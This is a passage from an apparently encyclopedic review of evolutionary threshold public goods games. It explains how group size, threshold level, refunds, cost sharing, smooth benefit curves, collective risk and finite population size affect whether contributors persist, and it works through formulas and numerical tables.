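This limit is 0.37 for M = 2, 0.27 for M = 3 and 0.18 for M = 6. Contributors can persist in groups of any size if c/b is below the limit, but only up to a maximum group size if c/b is above it. Nöldeke and Peña calculated that this maximum is 22 when M = 6 and c/b = 0.2. In groups of 22, about a quarter of individuals contribute at the stable mixture and just under half of groups succeed, but in groups of 23 contributors die out.

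### Why larger groups succeed less often

Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". Nöldeke and Peña proved a version of this for the threshold game. With the threshold M fixed at 2 or more, both the average payoff and the chance of success at the stable mixture fall with every extra member, until contributors either disappear or approach the large-group limit.

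This needed proof because two effects oppose each other. At any given x, a larger group has more potential contributors and succeeds more often, but x itself falls as the group grows. To find out which effect is larger, Nöldeke and Peña looked at how many of an individual's companions contribute. At the stable mixture, the probability that exactly M−1 contribute is c/b, whatever the group size. They showed that every smaller number becomes more likely as the group grows. For M = 3 and c/b = 0.2, the chance that fewer than two companions contribute is 4.6 per cent in groups of five, 10.4 per cent in groups of ten and 13.1 per cent in groups of 20.

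Fewer individuals pay the cost in larger groups. A free rider receives the benefit only if at least M of its companions contribute, so its payoff falls. Contributors earn the same as free riders at the stable mixture, so the average payoff falls too. The chance of success equals the average payoff plus the average cost, both measured in units of b. Since both are lower in larger groups, the chance of success is also lower.

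Hindriks and Pancs concluded in 2002 that group size has an indeterminate effect on success. Nöldeke and Peña found that this is true at the barrier, where success can rise or fall as N increases, but the average payoff always rises. A population doesn't stay at the barrier, so the result for the stable mixture is the one that matters for evolution.

Nöldeke and Peña found that, in sufficiently large groups, the number of contributors per group rises with N when the cost ratio c/b is below a certain value and falls when it is above that value. For M = 3 that value is about 0.099, which is why the number fell in the table above, where c/b was 0.2. At c/b = 0.05, the number rises from 4.5 in groups of five to 5.8 in very large groups, which increases the total cost of contributing, while the chance of success drops from 99 to 93 per cent.

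All these comparisons assume that each member receives b however many others there are. That suits an alarm call better than a carcass, because meat eaten by one animal isn't available to another. Suppose that a carcass is worth 14, hunting costs 1 and the group needs three hunters. Each of four animals gets 3.5, while each of five gets 2.8. Going from four to five then raises the barrier from 0.398 to 0.422 and cuts the stable share from 0.876 to 0.578. If the carcass is worth 20, the extra animal matters less and the barrier falls from 0.311 to 0.286, although the stable share still falls. Peña and Nöldeke used these two cases to show that sharing can cancel the lower barrier that larger groups otherwise have.

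### When the threshold grows with the group

Other tasks need a certain fraction of the group, such as a majority, so the threshold rises with N. As N grows, the highest cost ratio that contributors can tolerate shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√N, which is a harsher limit than when M is fixed.

To see why, let φ = (M−1)/(N−1), which is the share of contributors at which the pivot probability peaks. The height of the peak, γ, contains a binomial coefficient made of three factorials. Stirling's approximation replaces n! with √(2πn)(n/e)<sup>n</sup>. When all three factorials are replaced, the large powers cancel and leave

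$$\gamma\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(N-1)\,\varphi(1-\varphi)}}.$$

The square root contains (N−1)φ(1−φ), the variance of the number of contributing companions. If φ stays about the same as the group grows, the typical deviation from the average grows with √N. The number of contributing companions can then plausibly take more values, and an individual is pivotal at only one of them.

When the threshold is a bare majority, M = (N+1)/2, γ is 0.375 in groups of five, 0.176 in groups of 21 and 0.080 in groups of 101. In groups of 1,001 it is 0.025, so b would have to be about 40 times c for contributors to persist. When c/b is 0.2, they can persist in groups of 15 but not in groups of 17. Even at 15 their position is weak, because the barrier (0.459) is close to the stable share (0.541), and only 63 per cent of groups succeed at that share. Halving the cost ratio roughly quadruples the largest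 group size at which contributors can persist.

Palfrey and Rosenthal argued in 1984 that when the threshold M is proportional to group size, mixed equilibria disappear at any positive cost once groups are large enough. Only equilibria in which each player's choice is certain survive in groups of every size. In one such equilibrium, exactly M particular members contribute, but randomly formed groups can't arrange which members those will be.

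How the threshold grows with group size matters even for groups that can organize. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups whose members have private information and follow the best scheme that gives them reason to report it honestly and do as asked. As the group becomes very large, its chance of success approaches either one or zero, depending on how quickly the fraction of members who must contribute falls.

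### When only a few members may free ride

Some tasks succeed only if almost everyone contributes. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2024) models groups that succeed as long as no more than a fixed number of members free ride. At any given group size, this is an ordinary threshold game in which a group of N members needs M contributors and can have up to N−M free riders. But because N−M stays fixed as the group grows, each new member raises the threshold by one.

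The results for a fixed M can be reused here by swapping the two types. An individual is pivotal when exactly N−M of its companions free ride, and this probability depends on the share of free riders just as the earlier one depended on the share of contributors. Since both crossings fell before, the share of free riders now falls at both. The stable share of contributors therefore rises towards 1 as groups grow, but so does the barrier. If c/b = 0.2 and the group can carry two free riders:

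| N | M | Invasion barrier | Stable share | Groups that succeed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.240 | 0.760 | 91% | 0.75b |
| 10 | 8 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 90% | 0.73b |
| 20 | 18 | 0.826 | 0.944 | 90% | 0.71b |

Large groups do far better here than with a fixed threshold, where success fell to 70 per cent at N = 20, but contributors must already make up 83 per cent of the population before they can increase. Peña and colleagues proved that in very large groups the range of starting shares that leads to the stable mixture shrinks to nothing. In tasks of this kind, cooperation can persist in a population that already has it, but it becomes steadily harder to start as groups grow.

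The average payoff still falls with N. In the limit of large groups, this is because nearly everyone bears the cost c and some groups fail even so. The chance of success can rise or fall with N, because it combines a falling payoff with a rising average cost. When a group can carry one free rider, the chance of success rises slightly as groups grow from three members to ten at c/b = 0.305, but falls slightly over the same range at 0.31. At c/b = 0.1, the chance of success in very large groups is 99.4 per cent if they can carry one free rider and 93.7 per cent if they can carry four.

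As groups grow, the highest tolerable cost ratio also approaches a positive limit, unlike in the majority case. The limit is 1/e (about 0.37) when one member may free ride and about 0.27 when two may. If nobody may free ride (M = N), any cost below b is tolerable, but the barrier at c/b = 0.2 rises from 0.669 in groups of five to 0.919 in groups of 20.

Predicting how group size affects a real species therefore requires knowing what determines its threshold. This can be hard to establish, as in the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*. When its cells starve, they gather into a structure in which some die to form a stalk and the others become spores. Archetti treated this as a task that needs enough stalk cells. Peña and colleagues suggest that it may instead depend on a cap on the number of spores the stalk must hold up. Larger gatherings should have a smaller share of stalk cells in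 the first case and a larger share in the second.

Peña and colleagues also discuss Arabian babblers, songbirds that post sentinels in treetops. When a sentinel spots a raptor, the birds foraging below can hide in a thicket or fly up and join in calling at it. They fly up in more than 80 per cent of cases. A hiding bird is easy to catch when it comes out, so the raptor may stay if enough birds hide. The outcome would then depend on the number of free riders rather than the number of callers. Peña and colleagues acknowledge that the match with the model is imperfect, because the first bird to leave the thicket is the most likely victim, whereas in the model free riders suffer no more from failure than anyone else.

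### Raising the threshold in a group of fixed size

De Jaegher showed that raising the threshold can make cooperation more likely. When contributing greatly reduces an individual's fitness, cooperation may be possible at low and high thresholds but impossible in between. A group of five might therefore cooperate to hunt prey that needs four hunters but not prey that needs two.

The reason again lies in the height of the pivot probability's peak. If M is low, the peak occurs where few individuals contribute. If M is high, it occurs where nearly all do. In both cases companions are mostly of one type, so their number of contributors is fairly predictable and can match M−1 quite often. When about half the population contributes, the number varies most and any particular value is less likely. De Jaegher proved that γ falls until M reaches the middle of its range and then rises again, with the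 same value at M and at N−M+1. For N = 5:

| M | Highest tolerable c/b | Barrier at c/b = 0.4 | Stable share at c/b = 0.4 | Barrier at c/b = 0.2 | Stable share at c/b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 0.205 | none | 0.331 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.184 | 0.325 | 0.060 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.375 | none | 0 | 0.240 | 0.760 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.675 | 0.816 | 0.450 | 0.940 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.795 | 1 | 0.669 | 1 |

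A share of zero contributors is also stable at every threshold above 1. With c/b = 0.4, contributors can't persist if a group needs three of them, but they can make up 82 per cent of the population if it needs four. With c/b between 0.42 and 1, they can persist only if the threshold is one contributor or every member of the group.

In *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, Archetti had attributed the dip to wasted contributions. A contribution is wasted if too few others contribute to reach the threshold, or if enough others contribute already. The first risk is absent when M = 1 and grows as M rises, while the second is absent when M = N and grows as M falls, so contributors face both at intermediate thresholds. In Archetti's calculations for groups of 20, failure was most likely at these thresholds.

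The gap is wider in larger groups. With N = 20 and c/b = 0.2, contributors can persist if the threshold is 6 or less, or 15 or more, but not if it is from 7 to 14. At a threshold of 15, however, the barrier is 0.716 and the stable share is 0.757, so contributors need a large majority before they can spread, and a fairly small loss from the stable share is enough to send them to extinction.

The table for N = 5 shows the same trade-off. At c/b = 0.2, where contributors can persist at every threshold, each increase in M raises both the stable share and the barrier. Whether a higher threshold "encourages" cooperation then depends on what one measures. Multiplying De Jaegher's probability that cooperation evolves (the distance from the barrier to 1) by the payoff at the cooperative state gives the average payoff over all possible starting shares:

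| M | Groups that succeed at c/b = 0.2 | Payoff at the cooperative state, c/b = 0.2 | Average over starting shares, c/b = 0.2 | Average over starting shares, c/b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 0.80b | 0.80b | 0.60b |
| 2 | 87% | 0.76b | 0.71b | 0.32b |
| 3 | 91% | 0.75b | 0.57b | 0 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.78b | 0.43b | 0.14b |
| 5 | 100% | 0.80b | 0.27b | 0.12b |

At the lower cost, the payoff in the cooperative state is slightly lower at the middle threshold than at the others. As the threshold rises, success improves, but the average payoff over starting shares falls steadily. De Jaegher acknowledges that the effect is ambiguous when costs are low. At the higher cost, the middle threshold is worst on every measure, as he claims, but results improve only modestly above it. A group that needs four contributors gets less than half the average payoff of a group that needs two.

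De Jaegher links the high-cost result to the "common-enemy" hypothesis, which goes back at least to Peter Kropotkin and holds that harsh environments promote cooperation. Earlier support came from models in which harsher conditions make each contribution more valuable. In De Jaegher's model, the value of a pivotal contribution stays at b, and only the chance of being pivotal changes. This separates the two mechanisms, but a real increase in difficulty may combine them. A larger prey animal may need more hunters, but it also provides more meat, which would lower c/b. On networks, where contributors can cluster, simulations have given the opposite pattern, with the most cooperation at intermediate thresholds.

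Contributors can also persist in a larger group when they couldn't in a smaller one, if the threshold rises even faster than group size. At c/b = 0.4, they can't persist in a group of five that needs three contributors, but they can in a group of six that needs five, where the barrier is 0.759 and the stable share is 0.837. This is consistent with the finding that extra members are harmful when the threshold stays the same, because here the larger group can carry only one free rider instead of two.

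De Jaegher predicts that cooperation by a few members or by most of them should be more common in nature than cooperation by about half. He assumes that every threshold and every cost ratio between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In groups of four, the volunteer's dilemma and the game that needs everyone then each cover 25 per cent of cases, games with a barrier and a stable mixture cover 22 per cent, and contributors can't persist in the remaining 28 per cent. But there is no reason to expect thresholds and costs to be spread evenly in nature, and he notes that nobody has systematically compared the prediction with known cases. By his own calculations, the prediction is also weaker for large groups, because the two extreme thresholds are a small fraction of the possible ones.

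The outcome also depends on the population's history, because when the threshold rises, evolution continues from the current share of contributors. Suppose a population with groups of five and c/b = 0.2 begins with M = 1. Rare contributors invade and reach a share of 0.331. If the threshold then rises to 2, this share is well above the new barrier of 0.060, so contributors increase to 0.550. Further threshold increases to 3, 4 and 5, with enough time between them, raise the share to 0.760, 0.940 and finally 1. If the threshold had gone directly from 1 to 5, the starting share of 0.331 would have been below the barrier of 0.669, and contributors would have died out.

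Raising the threshold M gradually doesn't work at c/b = 0.4. The share of contributors reaches 0.205 at M = 1 and 0.325 at M = 2, but contributors disappear at M = 3. Raising M to 4 makes a stable share of 0.816 possible but doesn't bring them back.

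## Refunds, shared costs and other payoff rules

The results on group size and threshold are for games in which every contributor loses c whether or not its group succeeds, and every member of a successful group receives exactly b. Changing either rule changes the gains from contributing, d<sub>0</sub> to d<sub>N−1</sub>.

If M is 2 or more, a lone contributor can't produce the benefit, so d<sub>0</sub> is minus the cost of a failed attempt. Rare contributors can invade only if failed attempts cost nothing or if groups below the threshold still get some benefit. Other changes to the payoffs shift the barrier to invasion without removing it.

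The table compares four ways of charging contributors. Under the last rule, c is the amount each contributor pays when exactly M contribute. The barriers and stable shares are for N = 5, M = 3 and c/b = 0.2.

| Who pays | Gain if k < M−1 | Gain if k = M−1 | Gain if k ≥ M | Barrier | Stable shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contributors | −c | b−c | −c | 0.240 | 0 and 0.760 |
| Only contributors in successful groups | 0 | b−c | −c | none | 0.767 |
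| Only contributors in failed groups | −c | b | 0 | 0.207 | 0 and 1 |
| All contributors, who split the cost after a success | −c | b−c | −Mc/(k+1) | 0.238 | 0 and 0.807 |

### Charging only for success or only for failure

Crowdfunding campaigns often refund pledges if they miss their target. Peña and colleagues credit the evolutionary analysis of such refunds to Höffler (1999) and Herold (2012), who found a single stable mixture when M is below N. The sign-change method gives the same result, because the list of gains starts with zeros, which don't count, followed by one plus and then only minuses.

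The gain function shows why the barrier disappears. Write p(x) for the probability of being pivotal and P(x) for the probability that at least M−1 companions contribute, which is when a contributor has to pay. Then

$$g(x)=b\,p(x)-c\,P(x),$$

and contributors increase when p/P is above c/b. This ratio is the probability that a contributor in a successful group was pivotal. When contributors are rare, the few groups that succeed almost always have exactly M of them, so the ratio is close to 1. It falls steadily towards zero as contributors become common, and it therefore equals c/b at exactly one share for any c below b.

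In a group of five that needs three contributors, refunds barely change the stable share of contributors at c/b = 0.2. At that share, contributors are in successful groups about 96 per cent of the time, so they rarely collect a refund. At c/b = 0.5, contributors die out without refunds but settle at a share of 0.538 with them. If everyone has to contribute (M = N), refunds let contributors take over completely, because nobody can free ride on a success.

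Even with refunds, rare contributors gain very little. When 1 per cent of the population contributes, their average advantage is only about 0.0005b, compared with a loss of about 0.2b without refunds. The barrier also disappears only if the refund is complete. If a failed attempt still costs 0.01b, a twentieth of the full cost, the barrier returns at a contributor share of 4.8 per cent. Animals that have already chased their prey can't get the energy back, so a full refund seems more plausible for pledges than for hunts.

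Herold also studied the opposite rule, in which contributors suffer a loss only if the group fails. This might describe a flock mobbing a predator, if the predator injures its attackers only when too few join in to drive it away. For M of 2 or more, the gain from contributing is negative when fewer than M − 1 others contribute, positive when exactly M − 1 do, and zero when more do. A barrier therefore separates two stable states, one in which everyone contributes and one in which no one does. Above the barrier, contributors lose nothing in groups that would have succeeded anyway, and they occasionally turn a failure into a success. Free riders therefore decline, but very slowly towards the end, when one more contribution rarely changes whether a group succeeds.

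Refunding failed contributions removes the barrier to invasion by rare altruists, but free riders remain in the population whenever the threshold M is below the group size N. Waiving the cost of successful contributions removes the free riders, although altruists must still overcome the barrier to invade.

### Splitting the cost

Some tasks need a fixed amount of work, so each contributor does less when more join in. In 2007, Zheng and colleagues analysed a many-player snowdrift game of this kind, in which one contributor is enough. A contributor with k contributing companions pays c/(k+1), so its gain is b−c if it is alone and −c/(k+1) otherwise. This is one sign change, from plus to minus, as in the ordinary volunteer's dilemma. Rare contributors invade and settle where

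$$\frac{Nx(1-x)^{N-1}}{1-(1-x)^{N}}=\frac{c}{b}.$$

The numerator is the probability that a group has exactly one contributor, and the denominator is the probability that it has at least one. In groups of five with c/b = 0.2, the stable share of contributors is 0.464, up from 0.331 when every contributor pays the full cost. Sharing the cost lowers the failure rate from 13 to about 4 per cent and raises the average payoff from 0.80b to 0.92b.

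Archetti and Scheuring report that the share of contributors in this game falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, so it becomes negligible in groups of several hundred. But the number of contributors per group doesn't vanish. At c/b = 0.2, it approaches about 2.7, compared with 1.6 when each contributor bears the full cost. The average payoff rises with group size, from 0.89b in pairs to 0.93b in very large groups, whereas without cost sharing it stays at 0.80b. Larger groups still fail more often, and they fall further short of the payoff they would get if everyone contributed, which rises from 0.90b in pairs to nearly b in very large groups.

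When the task needs several contributors, sharing the cost no longer lets them invade. Souza and colleagues had in mind jobs such as building a church or piling up sandbags before a flood, where too few workers exhaust themselves without succeeding. In their model, each contributor to a failed attempt bears the same cost as if exactly M had contributed, so contributing alone still brings a net loss. Sharing lowers that cost only when more than M contribute, which is rare near the barrier and common near the stable mixture. For N = 5, M = 3 and c/b = 0.2, sharing lowers the barrier only from 0.240 to 0.238 but raises the stable share of contributors from 0.760 to 0.807.

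Sharing also raises the highest ratio c/b at which contributors persist, from 0.375 to 0.414 in this example. Souza and colleagues express their results in terms of the total cost, Mc, and point out that contributors can persist even when this total exceeds b. Here the limit is 1.24b. This is possible because at least three individuals divide the cost of a successful attempt and all five receive b.

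### Benefits that grow above the threshold

Lionesses in Etosha National Park in Namibia hunt in formation. Two drive the prey from the sides towards one or two others that lie in wait. This takes at least three lionesses, and four do better. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) uses this hunt to motivate a game in which the benefit keeps rising with each contributor above the threshold. If j members contribute and j is at least M, every member gets jb/N, so b is again the benefit when everyone contributes. Groups below the threshold get nothing, and every contributor loses c in either case.

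The gain from contributing is then −c when fewer than M−1 others contribute, Mb/N − c when exactly M−1 do, and b/N − c when more do. The benefit is large in the middle case because the Mth contributor releases the value of all M contributions at once. Because a lone contributor still loses c, rare contributors can't invade however large b is. But if b exceeds Nc, an extra contributor gains even in a group that would have succeeded without it, so full contribution becomes stable.

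If b is below Nc, contributors can persist only in a mixture, and only if b is large enough. The gain function is

$$g(x)=\frac{b}{N}\Big[M\,p(x)+\Pr(\text{at least }M\text{ companions contribute})\Big]-c .$$

The bracket peaks at x = M/N. For N = 5 and M = 3 the peak is 1.512, so contributors need b to exceed 5c/1.512, or 3.31c. (Pacheco and colleagues print the reciprocal of this critical value, but the value here follows from their gain function.) At b = 4c there is a barrier at x = 0.412 and a stable mixture at x = 0.816. At b = 6c the barrier is at x = 0.288, and contributors take over once they pass it.

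In the linear game, the population switches from all free riders to all contributors at b = 5c. Adding the threshold helps contributors when b is between 3.31c and 5c, because it gives pivotal individuals a large return. Above 5c, the threshold hurts contributors because it stops them from spreading when rare.

### When the threshold is a smooth curve

Many biological benefits rise along an S-shaped curve with no sharp step. Tumour cells, for example, secrete growth factors that diffuse to their neighbours, and the effect on cell growth usually follows such a curve. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Coexistence of cooperation and defection in public goods games*, studied benefits of this shape using the logistic function. Archetti (2018), in *How to Analyze Models of Nonlinear Public Goods*, gives the general version. With i contributors, each member receives b·B(i), where

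$$B(i)=\frac{\ell(i)-\ell(0)}{\ell(N)-\ell(0)},\qquad \ell(i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s(h-i/N)}} .$$

The parameter h sets the fraction of contributors at which the curve is steepest, and s sets how steep it is there. As s grows, the curve approaches the sharp threshold, and as s approaches zero, it approaches the straight line of the linear game. The gain from contributing is b[B(k+1) − B(k)] − c.

The essential difference from a sharp threshold is that a lone contributor now produces a little benefit. If its own share of that benefit exceeds its cost, it can invade. Archetti distinguishes five outcomes as the cost falls:

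- Above the peak of the average benefit from contributing, contributors die out.
- Just below that peak, there is a barrier and a stable mixture.
- At a lower cost, only one of the two remains. Curves that rise late (h above 0.5) keep the barrier, and curves that rise early keep the mixture.
- If the cost is below the smallest increase in benefit, contributors take over from any starting share.

How well the sharp threshold approximates a smooth curve depends on the cost. In groups of five with h = 0.5, the steepest part of the curve lies between two and three contributors, so the matching threshold is M = 3:

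| Steepness s | Rare contributors invade if c/b is below | Contributors can persist if c/b is below | Barrier at c/b = 0.2 | Stable share at c/b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.239 | 0.214 | 0.786 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.293 | 0.221 | 0.779 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.344 | 0.233 | 0.767 |
| Sharp threshold | 0 | 0.375 | 0.240 | 0.760 |

At c/b = 0.2, the sharp threshold gives nearly the right barrier and stable share, even for the gentlest curve. It is less accurate at higher costs. At c/b = 0.3, it predicts coexistence, but contributors die out under the curves with s = 5 and s = 10. At low costs, it wrongly predicts a barrier. With c/b = 0.03 and s = 10, a lone contributor gains from its own effort, and contributors then take over completely because this curve is symmetric.

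A curve that rises early can also remove the barrier at ordinary costs. With h = 0.3 and s = 10, the curve is steepest between one and two contributors, and one contributor alone produces 23 per cent of the full benefit. At c/b = 0.2, contributors invade when rare and settle at a share of 0.560. The matching sharp threshold, M = 2, gives almost the same stable share (0.550) but adds a barrier at 0.060. To know whether altruists could have started from rarity in a real population, a biologist would therefore need to measure how much benefit a lone contributor produces, which a model with a sharp threshold sets to zero.

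Archetti also offers an approximation for large groups, where the number of contributors stays close to its average. The equilibria then lie approximately where the slope of the benefit curve, as a function of x, equals Nc/b. He notes that the error grows with steepness and shrinks with group size. For the groups of five with s = 10, the approximation gives a highest tolerable cost ratio of about 0.51, but the true value is 0.293, so small groups need the exact equation.

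### Contributing to avoid a loss

In the collective-risk game, individuals contribute to keep what they already have. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, had climate change in mind, along with group hunting and public health. Each player starts with savings W, and contributors give up c. If at least M of the N members contribute, all players keep their remaining savings. Otherwise, the group suffers a loss with probability ρ, called the risk.

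In the equations of Santos and Pacheco, a free rider ends up with W in a successful group and with (1−ρ)W on average in a failing one, and a contributor always ends up with c less than a free rider in the same group. Adding a contributor changes what the savings are worth only when exactly M−1 companions contribute, and then it raises their expected value by ρW. The gains are therefore −c, ρW − c and −c, and

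$$g(x)=\rho W\,p(x)-c .$$

This is the ordinary threshold game with b = ρW, the expected loss that a successful group avoids. Everyone also always receives (1−ρ)W, which cancels when one payoff is subtracted from the other. All the earlier results for random groups apply, with c/(ρW) as the cost ratio.

Santos and Pacheco illustrate the game with groups of six that need three contributors, each giving a tenth of their savings. The pivot probability peaks at 0.346, so contributors can persist only if the risk is above 0.1/0.346, or 29 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, the barrier is 0.196 and the stable share is 0.631. At 100 per cent, they are 0.121 and 0.736. Higher risk lowers the barrier and makes contributors more common once established, but they can never invade when rare.

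That conclusion depends on a detail of the payoffs. The article's prose describes players in a failing group as losing their "remaining endowments". If contributors lose only what remains after contributing, they have less to lose than free riders. A failed contribution then costs (1−ρ)c on average instead of c, which amounts to a partial refund. At a risk of 50 per cent, the barrier falls to 0.131 and the stable share rises slightly to 0.637. If loss is certain, contributors and free riders in a failing group both end up with nothing, so a failed contribution leaves contributors no worse off than free riders, and the barrier disappears as it does under a full refund. Santos and Pacheco analysed the equations, but a game built from the verbal description would give a different result for rare contributors.

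They conclude that many small agreements may serve the climate better than one global summit. But when M is fixed, smaller groups also have a higher barrier, so the advice is most useful to a population that can cross it.

*Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* adds a shared risk of disaster to a linear public goods game. Each free rider in a group makes a disaster more likely. Protectors make the ordinary contribution and also pay to run a safeguard. If the group has at least M protectors, the probability of disaster falls for every member by a fraction equal to the safeguard's effectiveness.

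Because protectors recover their running cost only when they are pivotal, a more effective safeguard does not help them invade when rare if M is 2 or more, but it can help them persist. In the paper's main example, with groups of five and M = 2, a stable mixture of protectors and free riders appears once the safeguard removes about 53 per cent of the risk. At 70 per cent, protectors make up 45 per cent of that mixture. The required effectiveness rises to 66 per cent for M = 3 and 83 per cent for M = 4. At these higher thresholds, protectors and free riders can also balance each other at lower effectiveness, but ordinary contributors then invade the mixture.

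Populations made up entirely of free riders or entirely of ordinary contributors are also stable in this example. A single free rider among contributors saves 0.54 but raises the chance of disaster from zero to 75 per cent, and it loses 4 if disaster strikes. The population can therefore settle into any of three states, depending on its starting composition. These results are for one set of costs and risks. In another calculation with a larger loss, a stable mixture was possible in two separate ranges of effectiveness, so a larger loss doesn't simply make protection easier to sustain.

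### Returns that vary with the number of contributors

Economists often describe a public good by its rate of return. A group with j contributors multiplies their total contribution by r(j) and divides the result equally, so each member gets j·r(j)·c/N. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, let this rate change in a straight line from r<sub>1</sub>, when one member contributes, to r<sub>N</sub>, when all do. The gain from contributing is then

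$$d_k=c\left[\frac{1}{N}\left(r_1+\frac{2k\,(r_N-r_1)}{N-1}\right)-1\right].$$

This also changes in a straight line with k, so it can change sign at most once. A barrier and a stable mixture therefore can't occur together, as they do in the threshold game. Rare contributors invade if r<sub>1</sub> is above N, which means that a lone contributor gets back more than it paid. Contributors resist free riders if 2r<sub>N</sub> − r<sub>1</sub> is above N. If only one of these conditions holds, the two types do equally well at

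$$x^{*}=\frac{N-r_1}{2\,(r_N-r_1)}.$$

In groups of five, a rate that falls from 6 to 4 produces a stable mixture with 25 per cent contributors. A rate that rises from 2 to 5 produces a barrier at 50 per cent. Hauert and McAvoy treat threshold games as a special case in which the rate jumps from zero to a positive value.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, allow the rate to depend on the number of contributors in any way, but they ask a different question. Their population has a finite size Z, mutations are rare, and payoffs have only a weak influence on which strategies individuals copy. Under these conditions, contributors make up more than half of the population in the long run if

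$$r(N)>\frac{N(Z-1)}{Z-N}.$$

The only return in this condition is r(N), the return when everyone contributes, so moving the threshold or reshaping the benefit curve has no effect if r(N) stays the same. For groups of five in a population of 100, r(N) has to exceed 5.21. Wang and colleagues' simulations with linear, exponential and stepped rates of return agreed with the formula.

The intermediate returns cancel because the long-run balance depends on the gain function summed over every possible composition of the population. In a very large population, each d<sub>k</sub> has the same weight in that sum. The benefits added by successive contributors total b and the costs total Nc, so contributors are favoured if b is greater than Nc, as in the linear game.

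In a threshold game with N = 5, M = 3 and b = 4c, the replicator dynamics have a stable mixture with 71 per cent contributors, yet free riders are more common in the long-run average. Both results can hold because, when mutations are rare enough, chance eventually eliminates one type or the other, even from a mixture that selection would maintain in an infinite population. The population then spends nearly all its time with only contributors or only free riders, and the long-run average depends on how often it switches between the two.

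## Small populations: chance and the disadvantage of helping rivals

The replicator dynamics describe a population so large that one individual's help does not affect its competitors' average payoff and chance plays no part. Neither condition holds in a finite population of Z individuals. A contributor's group may include most of the free riders it competes with, so its help raises their average payoff as well as its own. Chance can also carry contributors past an invasion barrier or eliminate them from a stable mixture.

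### Drawing companions from a finite population

Suppose that i of the Z individuals are contributors. Nobody can be its own companion, so a contributor draws its N−1 companions from Z−1 others of whom i−1 contribute, while a free rider draws from Z−1 others of whom i contribute. Each companion drawn also changes the odds for the next. The number of contributing companions therefore follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement, instead of the binomial. If m of the Z−1 others contribute, the probability of drawing exactly k contributors is

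$$H_m(k)=\binom{m}{k}\binom{Z-1-m}{N-1-k}\Big/\binom{Z-1}{N-1},$$

and the average payoffs of contributors and free riders are

$$\pi_C(i)=b\sum_{k=M-1}^{N-1}H_{i-1}(k)-c,\qquad \pi_F(i)=b\sum_{k=M}^{N-1}H_i(k).$$

These are averages over every group that could form. Z therefore only has to be at least as large as N, not a multiple of it, as Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale (2013) point out in *Dynamic Properties of Evolutionary Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*.

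The difference between the two payoffs is easiest to find by comparing a contributor with one particular free rider. With probability (N−1)/(Z−1) they are in the same group, where they receive the same benefit and the contributor is c behind. Otherwise both draw their companions from the same Z−2 individuals, of whom i−1 contribute, and their benefits differ only when exactly M−1 companions contribute. The finite-population version of the gain function is therefore

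$$g(i)=b\,\frac{Z-N}{Z-1}\,q(i)-c,\qquad q(i)=\binom{i-1}{M-1}\binom{Z-i-1}{N-M}\Big/\binom{Z-2}{N-1}.$$

Here q(i) is the pivot probability, and (Z−N)/(Z−1) is the chance that a given rival is outside the contributor's group. In a very large population that chance is close to 1 and the earlier formula returns. For groups of five that need three contributors:

| Population size Z | Contributors never have an advantage if c/b is above | Contributors have an advantage at c/b = 0.2 when they number |
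|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | never |
| 10 | 0.286 | 4 to 6 |
| 20 | 0.334 | 6 to 14 |
| 100 | 0.367 | 26 to 74 |
| Very large | 0.375 | 24% to 76% of the population |

### Why helping the group can help rivals more

In the volunteer's dilemma (M = 1), a lone contributor earns b−c, its N−1 companions earn b and the Z−N free riders elsewhere earn nothing, so free riders earn b(N−1)/(Z−1) on average. The contributor does better than that average only if

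$$\frac{Z-N}{Z-1}>\frac{c}{b}.$$

In a population of 20 with c/b = 0.2, a lone contributor earns more than the average free rider in groups of up to 16. If b = 5 and c = 1, the contributor earns 4 at any group size, while free riders average 3.95 in groups of 16 and 4.21 in groups of 17. Even in groups of 17, contributing raises the contributor's own payoff from 0 to 4. But it also raises the payoff of 16 of its 19 competitors to 5, and in a population of fixed size a strategy spreads only by earning more than its competitors. When the group is the whole population (N = Z), a contributor earns c less than every free rider, however large b is.

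Pacheco and colleagues and Souza and colleagues both call this the spite effect and trace it to William Hamilton's 1970 work. In biology, spite means harming others at a cost to oneself. Withholding help from rivals fits that definition best when every member has to contribute (M = N). If 19 of 20 individuals contribute in groups of 17, again with b = 5 and c = 1, the lone free rider makes its own group fail and earns 0 instead of the 4 it would have earned by contributing. Its 16 companions each end up with −1 and the three contributors outside the group each earn 4, so contributors average −0.21, which is less than the free rider earns. If the group would have failed anyway, refusing to contribute would only save the free rider the cost. Kurokawa and Ihara (2013), in *Evolution of social behavior in finite populations*, found that social behaviours in many-player games can generally be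 classified only for a given mix of strategies in the group.

Population size can reverse the direction of selection even without a threshold. In the linear game, the gain from contributing becomes (b/N)(Z−N)/(Z−1) − c, where Z is the population size and N is the group size. Pacheco and colleagues give an example with groups of ten and b = 12c. Contributors take over an infinite population because b exceeds Nc. In a finite population, they have an advantage at every frequency if Z is above 55 and a disadvantage if it is below. At exactly 55, selection is neutral, so their frequency changes only by chance.

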